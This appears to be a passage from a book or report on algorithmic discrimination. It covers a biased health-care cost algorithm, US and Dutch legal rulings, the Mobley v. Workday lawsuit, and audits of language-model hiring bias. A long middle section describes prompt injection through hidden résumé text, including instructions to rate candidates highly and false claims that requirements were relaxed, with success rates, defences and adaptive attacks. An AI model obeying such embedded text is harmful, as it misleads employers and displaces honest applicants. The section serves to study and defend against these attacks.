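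UCLA Health is testing cost-based selection with a randomised trial. Each month it identifies the 500 Medicare Advantage patients with the highest predicted costs, and nurses contact a random half of them. The other half wait ten months unless their doctor asks for an earlier place. The trial can show whether the programme helps these patients, but not whether it would do more for sicker patients with lower costs, because they are never enrolled.

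The 2019 software broke no specific rule, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a rule for patient care decision support tools under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. The rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, prohibits health-care providers and other covered organisations from discriminating through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

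Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology reported at the time, in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, that changes in policy and staffing had made it unclear whether HHS would enforce the rule. A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation that October, but these concerned the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The text on decision support tools remained in the regulation in February 2026.

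The duty to search for risky tools would have covered the 2019 software only because its inputs included age and sex. An organisation that checked the inputs for race would have found nothing, since the racial bias came from the label. The general ban on discrimination is broader, but to find the bias, someone would still have had to compare patients' health at each score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

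Another legal route narrowed in July 2026, when HHS announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in *HHS Restores Title VI's Promise of Equal Protection for All* (2026). Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the department's earlier regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. The new rule removed the provisions on effects and applied immediately. The change matters for software like the 2019 algorithm, where the discriminatory effect was large and there was no evidence that anyone intended it. It did not repeal the separate regulation on decision support tools.

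California's guidance is much more relevant to the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* warns that using predictions from past claims data to decide patients' access to care may be unlawful if it disadvantages groups that have historically lacked access. A health system in California therefore has reason to examine the label its software predicts as well as the inputs, even if the software has no information about race.

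## Hidden text in job applications read by language models

Job applicants can always tamper with the documents that hiring software uses to assess them, because they write those documents themselves, whereas the health-care algorithm went wrong using bills that nobody had tampered with. Some applicants now add text to their résumés that only software will read.

Many employers screen applications with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The screening software combines the employer's instructions, the job description and the applicant's résumé into a *prompt*, the text given to the model. The model replies with a score, a ranking or a recommendation.

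*Prompt injection* means changing what a language model does by placing text in material it reads. It works because the model receives the whole prompt as one stream of text, without separate slots for instructions and data. The model has learned to recognise instructions from their wording and context, so a sentence in a résumé can have the same effect as one from the employer. The bank's scoring formula, by contrast, has a fixed slot for income and none for orders, so it can't process an applicant's income as an order to approve the loan.

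An applicant who hides text for a language model must also hide it from recruiters, who may open the same file. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that an injection has to survive text extraction but stay invisible on the page. Common document formats make this possible because they store text separately from its appearance.

Applicants are weaker attackers than the loan broker, who could submit hundreds of invented applications and compare the scores. Job applicants usually don't know which software the employer uses, apply once for each job, and learn only whether they advanced.

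### What 196,682 résumés contained

Until recently, most evidence of prompt injection came from laboratory tests and a few publicised incidents. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for it in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. One dataset has 83,277 résumés from a system that matches applicants to jobs and covers July 2024 to November 2025. The other has 113,405 résumés from several companies' applicant-tracking systems and goes back to July 2019.

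The researchers built two detectors that look for differences between what a person sees and what software extracts. The first applies fixed rules to the size and contrast of each piece of text. If any text is nearly invisible, a language model judges whether the applicant hid it on purpose. The second detector uses a model that can read images to compare a picture of every page with the extracted text and identify any text missing from the picture.

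Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

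These checks imply that about 86 per cent of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 93 per cent for the image-based one. But the rule-based detector was 18 times faster and over 100 times cheaper, so the researchers used it for the full datasets. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent (1.19 per cent of the newer dataset and 0.91 per cent of the older one).

This is not quite the conservative lower bound that Zhang and colleagues call it. The detector may have missed some cases, as they note, but about one in seven of its flags was wrong. In the 62,029 résumés that both detectors read, it raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 cases that the image-based detector caught. Correcting for both lowers the rate there from about 1.3 to 1.2 per cent. The résumés that neither detector flagged add more uncertainty. A sample of 100 of them contained no cases, but the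 rate among them could still be up to 3 per cent, which would mean about 1,800 more cases. The true share could therefore be several times higher than 1 per cent, though it is unlikely to be much lower.

In the older dataset, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent by the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset, the share fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 per cent, but the estimated monthly number of résumés with hidden text still grew because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

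In over 90 per cent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was professional content and contained no instructions. Most often it listed skills, but it also included work experience, qualifications and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Instructions to the model appeared in 9.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the newer dataset and 4.3 per cent in the older one, about 140 résumés in total, or one in 1,400 of all those examined.

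Some applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before screening with language models was common, because older software searched résumés for keywords and a hidden list of skills could help an applicant match more of them. Zhang and colleagues count such lists as prompt injection because they are meant to influence the screening, but many would have been just as useful against a simple word search.

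General-purpose detectors of prompt injection mostly look for suspicious instructions, so they perform badly on résumés. Hidden text in a résumé can be something normal, such as a list of programming languages, and is then suspicious only because someone hid it. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. One found only 7 of the 100 and another only 5. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text.

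### Which applicants hid text

Zhang and colleagues also compared how often different kinds of applicants hid text. People with a master's degree did so slightly more often than people with a bachelor's degree, at 1.26 against 1.07 per cent in the newer dataset, and the older dataset shows a similar difference. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. In the newer dataset, the rate was 1.29 per cent for applicants in Asia, 1.23 per cent in Europe and 1.01 per cent in North America.

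The technology industry had by far the most cases, but mainly because it had the most applicants. Its rate was close to the average. Entertainment and property had higher rates, based on 13 cases or fewer in each dataset.

These differences are small enough that detector errors could explain some of them. The detector's false alarms often came from decorative text, unusual headers or fragments left by document converters, and the use of such templates and tools may vary between countries and professions. The researchers left out groups with fewer than five cases, including all applicants from Africa and South America. HireEZ had removed names and other personal details, and the study has no figures by race or sex, so it cannot show whether any protected group hides text or is wrongly flagged more often than others. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use the group rates to prejudge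 individuals.

The study also has no hiring outcomes. Whether hidden text gets anyone an interview is a question for experiments.

### How much hidden text changes a decision

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, paired real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and asked language models to rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text to the profiles and counted how often the rating improved. The table gives results for three models from 2024 and 2025, one of them at two settings.

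| Content of the hidden text | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | GPT-5 mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the job advertisement | 6.6% | 13.5% | 93.7% | 9.1% |
| An instruction to rate the candidate highly | 12.6% | 39.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Invented work experience | 40.0% | 28.9% | 97.1% | 16.6% |
| A claim that the employer had relaxed the requirements | 97.5% | 33.0% | 95.9% | 38.1% |

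The same model could have almost no resistance to hidden text or resist it fairly well, depending on how much reasoning it did before answering. Of the types of hidden text, false claims about the job's requirements were usually the most effective and keywords the least. Some of the smallest figures may be partly due to chance, because a model's rating can change between runs even when the résumé stays the same.

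Real applicants hide keywords more often than any other text, yet keywords improved the rating in fewer than a quarter of cases for every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at their minimal settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords may still help before a language model rates the résumé, because many employers' systems first sort it into fields such as skills and education and match those against the job. Applicants may also be using an old trick that no longer works well.

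To test whether hidden text could promote clearly unsuitable candidates, Mu and colleagues asked three people with technical hiring experience to judge 61 pairs of jobs and candidates. All three rejected the candidate in 19 of them. Without hidden text, the models rated 5.3 per cent of these unsuitable candidates as a potential or strong match. With it, they rated 42.2 per cent that way, averaged over all the models and types of attack, though the sample is very small.

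The models in these experiments judge each applicant separately, but many employers rank applicants against each other, so moving one applicant up pushes others down. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job and added a line of praise or an instruction to some of them. When all ten applicants were equally qualified and only one résumé had the extra text, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up by about four places on average. GPT-4o mini moved it up by 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for an instruction.

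The advantage shrank steadily as more résumés contained the extra text, and had nearly disappeared once about eight of the ten did. Some of the decline was inevitable, because the ranks from 1 to 10 always add up to 55, so if all ten applicants use the same trick, their average gain has to be zero. An applicant therefore benefits most when few others cheat, and the harm falls mostly on those who don't.

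In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an instruction in the résumé of one of the less experienced applicants raised that applicant by an average of 6.5 places. This suggests that weaker candidates often outranked stronger ones, though Baxi and colleagues write that this happened "occasionally". Only four of the other applicants were equally inexperienced, so anyone who rose by more than four places must have overtaken someone with more experience. The average rise was smaller with GPT-4o mini, at 2.6 places. The study used only one job and measured quality only by years of experience, so the effects may differ in size in real applicant pools.

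### Marking, filtering and training

One defence, which engineers call *channel separation*, is to show the model where the résumé begins and ends. The software puts the résumé between special markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as information about the candidate, never as an instruction. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't fake the end of the résumé.

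Barach compared channel separation with filters that removed hidden text, unusual characters and suspicious phrases. Of the injections in 72 résumés, 12 succeeded against all the filters together, while none succeeded against channel separation alone. However, the screener was a simple program that Barach had written to obey instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside, so separation was bound to work. Barach acknowledges that a real language model would respect the markers only imperfectly.

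Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four current models on résumés with embedded requests, some of which claimed that a manager had already approved the candidate. They report that separating the résumé from the instructions reduced compliance with the requests from about 96 to below 6 per cent, though some models benefited more than others. GPT-OSS-120B needed only a warning that the résumé was untrusted. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed some requests even after the researchers replaced every space in the résumé with a special character to help the model recognise the applicant's text.

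Users inside the company, as well as applicants, might try to influence the model. Roy and colleagues also let ordinary users ask it to waive a mandatory qualification, which only an authorised administrator was allowed to do. With no rule about permissions, the models complied 65 per cent of the time. Stating who had permission reduced this to 6 per cent, and marking the user's text as well reduced it to about 1 per cent. The wording of a request is therefore not enough to identify an attack, because an administrator could legitimately make the same request.

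Training can also help. Mu and colleagues inserted unrelated instructions into ordinary texts and trained a model to point them out instead of obeying them. Together with a warning in the prompt to reject anyone who tries to cheat, this cut the average success rate of attacks from about 42 to 16 per cent. But the defended model also accepted only 26.8 per cent of applicants who had hidden nothing, down from 46.2 per cent. Roughly two in five honest applicants who would have been accepted were therefore rejected because of the defence.

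A simpler method is to have the software read only what is visible on the page. This removes hidden keywords and hidden instructions without anyone having to decide why they were there. It does not help against visible text. The four injections that Barach's detector missed were all reworded instructions in plain view, though a recruiter who looked at the application would notice them. Applicants can also openly claim ten years of experience they don't have, which employers have always had to deal with by checking references.

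### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks, which broke many defences of image classifiers, are also a serious problem for language models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. In one, adaptive attacks beat all eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. In the other, they succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against twelve defences.

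Research from 2026 shows the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small model and found that the average success rate of the best attack on each rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent when attackers could adapt. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that do well on one set of tests often fail on others. The leading commercial models have become much better at resisting known attacks. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), less than 1 per cent of a large collection of attacks written by human testers succeeded against some versions of Gemini and Claude, but groups of AI agents working together could still find new attacks that worked.

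*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only one defence withstood an automated attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models protected in nine different ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The successful defence was ordinary program code that checked each reply and blocked any that contained a secret. Hiring software can't use this defence, because a recommendation to interview someone looks the same whether the applicant earned it or manipulated the model.

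Job applicants get too little feedback to adapt in this way on their own. Zhang and colleagues found only attacks that people could have written by hand, none of the computer-optimised kind that researchers study. That could change if a business bought the same screening software that employers use, tested attacks on it, and sold the results, much as the loan broker did.

### Unequal access to writing tools

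Applicants can also improve their chances without hidden text by asking a language model to rewrite their résumé. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) studied unequal access to these tools. They found that the more expensive models of the time raised résumés' scores in an open-source screening program more than cheap or free ones did. Some rewritten résumés from unqualified people scored as well as the original résumés of qualified people.

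In a proposed "two-ticket" scheme, the employer rewrites every résumé with its own language model, scores both versions, and uses the higher score. The name refers to the two chances each applicant gets.

Suppose a qualified applicant's original résumé scores just below the cut-off. Let *q* be the chance that the applicant's own tool raises it above the cut-off, and *h* the chance that the employer's tool does. The applicant fails only if both tools fail, so the chance of success is

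1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*).

If *q* is 0.6 for people with a good tool and 0.2 for people with a poor one, the gap is normally 40 percentage points. If *h* is 0.5, the two-ticket scheme raises their chances to 80 and 60 per cent, which halves the gap. In general, the scheme multiplies the gap by 1 − *h*, and each further rewrite by the employer does so again. The employer doesn't need to know who used which tool.

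Cohen and colleagues tested the two-ticket scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers in the technology sector. They gave half the applicants GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and the other half no tool. For a design job, with a cut-off chosen to keep out unqualified people, the software accepted 22 per cent of qualified applicants overall without the scheme, and the two groups' rates were 27 points apart (roughly 36 and 9 per cent). With the scheme, it accepted 38 per cent overall and the gap was 1 point. For a project manager's job, the scheme reduced the gap from 10 to 5 points. When the second group had GPT-4o mini, which was free, the gap was already small and the scheme made little difference.

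The mathematical guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Rewriting must change a résumé's style but not its facts, and the same cut-off must still exclude unqualified applicants after the employer's rewrite. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cut-off stays the same if the employer's tool is no better than the best one available to applicants. A better tool might lift unqualified applicants above the cut-off.

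The scheme could also create a security problem. If a résumé lists skills in hidden text, the employer's model might copy them into its rewritten version as visible text. The employer should therefore remove hidden text before the model rewrites the résumé. Otherwise, a scheme meant to be fair to applicants without good writing tools could help applicants who cheat.

### People wrongly flagged

Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 110 of roughly 61,000 applicants who had hidden no text, a false positive rate of about 0.2 per cent. But because so few applicants hide text, those 110 made up about one in seven of everyone it flagged. An employer who automatically rejected everyone flagged would regularly turn away honest applicants.

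Barach expects the harm to fall unevenly, because unusual formatting depends on the templates and software that applicants can get. A converter that leaves invisible fragments in a file could make an applicant look like a cheat, a risk that someone who paid for a professional résumé would avoid. This is plausible, but neither study measured it. Researchers would need to compare false positive rates between protected groups, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. Barach's detector flagged none of 32 clean résumés, but a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate as high as 9 per cent.

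Barach recommends sending flagged applications to a person instead of rejecting them. Software that ignores the hidden text also avoids harming honest applicants who are wrongly flagged. By contrast, Mu and colleagues included a warning in their prompt that instructed the model to reject any applicant it flagged as suspicious.

### Attack or self-defence

Applicants who hide keywords may believe they are protecting themselves from a bad filter. Suppose an employer's software looks for the word "bookkeeping" and would reject a woman who has spent ten years "keeping the accounts" of a small firm. The employer wants people who can do the job, and the keyword is a poor proxy for that ability. If she hides the word in her résumé, the employer gets a suitable candidate whom its software would otherwise have rejected.

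An applicant might instead use hidden text to claim qualifications they don't have, which deceives and harms the employer. Zhang and colleagues label all deliberately hidden content "malicious", but they cannot tell from their data how many of the hidden skills were real. Some applicants may have had the skills they listed and been dishonest only in hiding the text.

Even honest applicants have a weak case for hiding keywords. Someone with bookkeeping experience can write "bookkeeping" where a recruiter will see it and can ask about it. Hiding the word avoids that check. As the rankings of Baxi and colleagues show, it also takes places from other applicants, who did not design the filter. Hidden keywords are an attack, like the loan broker's split debts, because the employer does not want its software to count them.

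The applicant's complaint about the filter may still be justified. If the employer only blocks the hidden text, the software will keep rejecting good bookkeepers who describe their work without the expected keywords. Language models should be better than keyword searches at recognising such descriptions, but their judgements of who is suitable vary widely. Mu and colleagues gave three models the same 463 job-candidate pairs. DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted 80.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9 per cent. An applicant's chances may therefore depend more on which model the employer bought than on the résumé.

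### Secrecy and the right to contest a decision

Employers have a reason to keep their screening rules secret. If they published the exact weight of each keyword, every applicant would add the most valuable ones, and the keywords would soon no longer help the employer distinguish between applicants. But applicants who don't know the rules can't show that the software applied them wrongly or that the rules are unfair. Northpointe's refusal to disclose how it calculated COMPAS scores caused the same difficulty for defendants.

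A Dutch court had to weigh these interests in a case about welfare fraud detection. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to detect fraud involving social benefits, allowances and taxes. It combined data from different government organisations and compared people with profiles of known offenders. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), four local authorities had used it to draw up lists of suspects. The government would not reveal the risk model, even to the judges, saying that people could then adjust their behaviour.

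On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court weighed the government's interest in finding fraud against the intrusion into people's privacy and, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, found that interest not strong enough to justify the intrusion. It ordered the government to stop using the system. Privacy First, a Dutch organisation that helped bring the case, reports that the government did not appeal.

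The judges said there was a risk that SyRI would "inadvertently make connections based on bias", as quoted in EPIC's *Dutch Court Rules Secret Welfare Algorithm Violates Human Rights* (2020), but they did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. The government kept the model secret to stop fraudsters from evading the system, so nobody outside the government could test it for discrimination.

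The ruling shows that the risk of gaming does not always justify secrecy, though it concerned a government's use of personal data and does not directly settle what a private employer must disclose. The case for secrecy depends on what people could do with the information. Publishing the weight of a keyword makes cheating easy because anyone can add a word, but there is little harm in publishing a requirement for a nursing licence, which the employer can check.

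Some defences also work when everyone knows about them. Zhang and colleagues released the code for both their detectors, arguing that openness strengthens defences in the long run. An applicant who knows the software compares the extracted text with the visible page can avoid a flag by leaving the text visible, which is what the employer wants.

An employer can also explain a single decision without publishing the whole scoring method. To contest a rejection, an applicant mainly needs to know what text the software read and which requirements it considered unmet. The model's own explanation is not a reliable substitute for this information. Roy and colleagues found new problems in the model's stated reasons in all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision in their comparison. Some of the model's assessments contradicted the résumé, such as by listing a missing qualification as present.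 Roy and colleagues recommend that employers separately record the evidence, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception and the final decision, so that a reviewer can find where a decision went wrong.

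## Hiring software and the tests for discrimination

Rejected applicants often don't know whether software played a part in the decision, which makes the decision hard to contest. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using recruitment software from Workday, a large US vendor, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has since ruled several times on which laws apply to a software vendor, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

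### Suing the vendor

Many of Mobley's rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, according to the trade publication HR Dive, and he inferred from the timing that software had rejected him. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

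American law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected trait, for instance by throwing away applications from women. *Disparate impact* means using a rule or test that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a minimum height for office clerks would exclude far more women than men and has nothing to do with the work. Only disparate treatment requires intent. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact has to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity.

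In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, according to Clearinghouse's history of the case. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would not cover cases like that of the health-care algorithm.

Workday had argued that it sells software and is neither an employer nor an employment agency. The judge agreed that it was not an employment agency. But as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains, she held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. Otherwise, employers could hand a discriminatory screening process to a software company, and the company would escape liability.

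The same ruling limits who counts as an agent. Law and the Workplace (2024) describes the judge's example of an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants in a discriminatory way. The spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does, and at this stage the judge had to assume his allegations were true.

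In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a *collective action*, a lawsuit that people in the same position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform after September 2020 and did not get a recommendation from its software. One disputed tool compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

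The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) required the applicants only to make a plausible case that they had all faced the same policy, which is a low standard of proof. Its only legal effect was that the court could notify other people of the lawsuit. Workday could challenge the collective again after both sides had exchanged evidence.

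In June 2026, Workday asked the judge to dismiss parts of an expanded complaint, and she mostly refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that applicants living outside California may use the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The judge also let stand a disability claim alleging that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment. She dismissed a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a claim about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

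More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break it up, which would leave its members to sue individually. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or ranked them. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

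That comparison weakens any argument that rests on rejections alone, but it does not show that the features are harmless. Employers reject most applicants anyway, so a feature could considerably worsen older people's chances without changing what a typical rejected applicant sees. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual first check for disparate impact compares how often each group passes a selection step. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 100 of the men and 36 of the women. The pass rates are 50 and 36 per cent. Dividing the lower by the higher gives the *impact ratio*:

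0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible disparate impact. The employer in the example would have had to pass four more women to reach 0.8. The rule comes from guidelines issued in 1978 by federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination.

The rule is a looser version of demographic parity, one of the criteria from the COMPAS dispute, because it tolerates some difference in selection rates. An employer that fails it can still defend a test as job-related and necessary for the business. A fire service might justify a strength test this way, but the clerks' employer would struggle to justify a minimum height.

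An impact ratio can be unreliable when few people apply. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same shape, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If 68 per cent of the higher-scoring group passes, about 59 per cent of the other group does too, and the ratio is 0.86. If the employer raises the cut-off until only 5 per cent of the higher-scoring group passes, about 2.9 per cent of the other group does, and the ratio falls to 0.58. So the same software could pass the test at one company and fail it at another.

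### Federal retreat and local rules

The EEOC, a federal agency, had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, and cited its own guidance on measuring the impact of hiring software. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted this guidance.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 accordingly puts disparate treatment first and moves away from disparate impact, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree says the agency's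 timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.

Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the government's best-known explanation of how to test a selection method, but it would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Applicants can still sue for disparate impact, as Mobley has, but they have to find lawyers and obtain the data themselves, and someone rejected by software may never suspect discrimination strongly enough to try.

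State and city rules partly fill the gap. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Judge Lin interprets California's law as also making a vendor answerable for its own part in screening applicants.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so they could find no bias in a tool that disadvantaged older applicants. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so publishing a poor result is not itself a violation. A state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

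### Changing only the name

Impact ratios can't show why two groups have different pass rates. A *paired audit* isolates one possible cause by submitting two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. Any consistent difference in the responses must come from that signal.

Economists used the method on human employers first. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among Black Americans got callbacks 6.5 per cent of the time. The rate for names common among white Americans was about 3.2 percentage points higher, or about 50 per cent more callbacks.

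In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They collected 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a white-coded name and the other a Black-coded name.

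The prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. The model was given one candidate at a time and had to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers set each model to always give its most likely answer, so that random variation would not obscure the effect of the name.

Most pairs got the same answer twice and reveal nothing about a preference. The result depends on the *discordant* pairs, in which only one candidate got a "yes". With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The white-coded name won 953 times and the Black-coded name 443 times. The gap in callback rates is therefore

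(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

To check whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used *McNemar's test*. If the model had no preference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and each group should win about 698 times. For *b* wins by one group and *c* by the other, the test calculates

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here the statistic is 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186. If there were no preference, it would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because the four pairs for a job might get similar answers, the researchers also recalculated the uncertainty with each advertisement as one unit, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

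None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Two more showed gaps of about 0.4 points that were no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models, and four showed no significant gap. The researchers also compared male and female names for 13 of the models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.8 points in favour of women. The table shows some of the models with figures for both comparisons.

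| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Male minus female callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues take their human baseline from a 2022 field experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Gao and colleagues report that the experiment found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white-coded names within the same employer. GPT-3.5-turbo had a larger gap than this, and Llama-3.1-8B had a larger gap in the opposite direction.

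Whether a gap of 2.12 points would fail the four-fifths rule depends on the model's callback rate. If the rate for white-coded candidates is 50 per cent, the impact ratio is about 0.96, but at 8 per cent it is about 0.74, which fails.

The researchers suggest that companies overcorrected for an earlier bias when they trained newer models to follow human preferences, and have since moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the audit did not compare models before and after such training, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The prompt is also very different from a real screening system. It gave the employer, job title, place and date but did not describe the duties, so the models had little besides the profile to judge candidates on.

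The averages also don't show how many candidates of both groups would have got a different answer under another name. Llama-3.1-8B had 3,643 discordant pairs, about 15 per cent of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it favoured the Black-coded name in roughly 2,180 of these and the white-coded name in 1,460. If the two counts had been equal, the gap would have been zero and the model would have passed the audit while still deciding thousands of cases by name. Under the criterion from the COMPAS debate that similar people should be treated similarly, each of these cases would count as unfair.

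### Audits with other designs

Earlier research found more bias against Black applicants. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested *retrieval* models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank candidates by how close the lists are. They found racial and gender disparities when they changed the names, according to a review of the field by Roy and colleagues. Retrieval models don't answer questions about whom to interview, so training a chatbot to answer such questions fairly would not necessarily correct these disparities.

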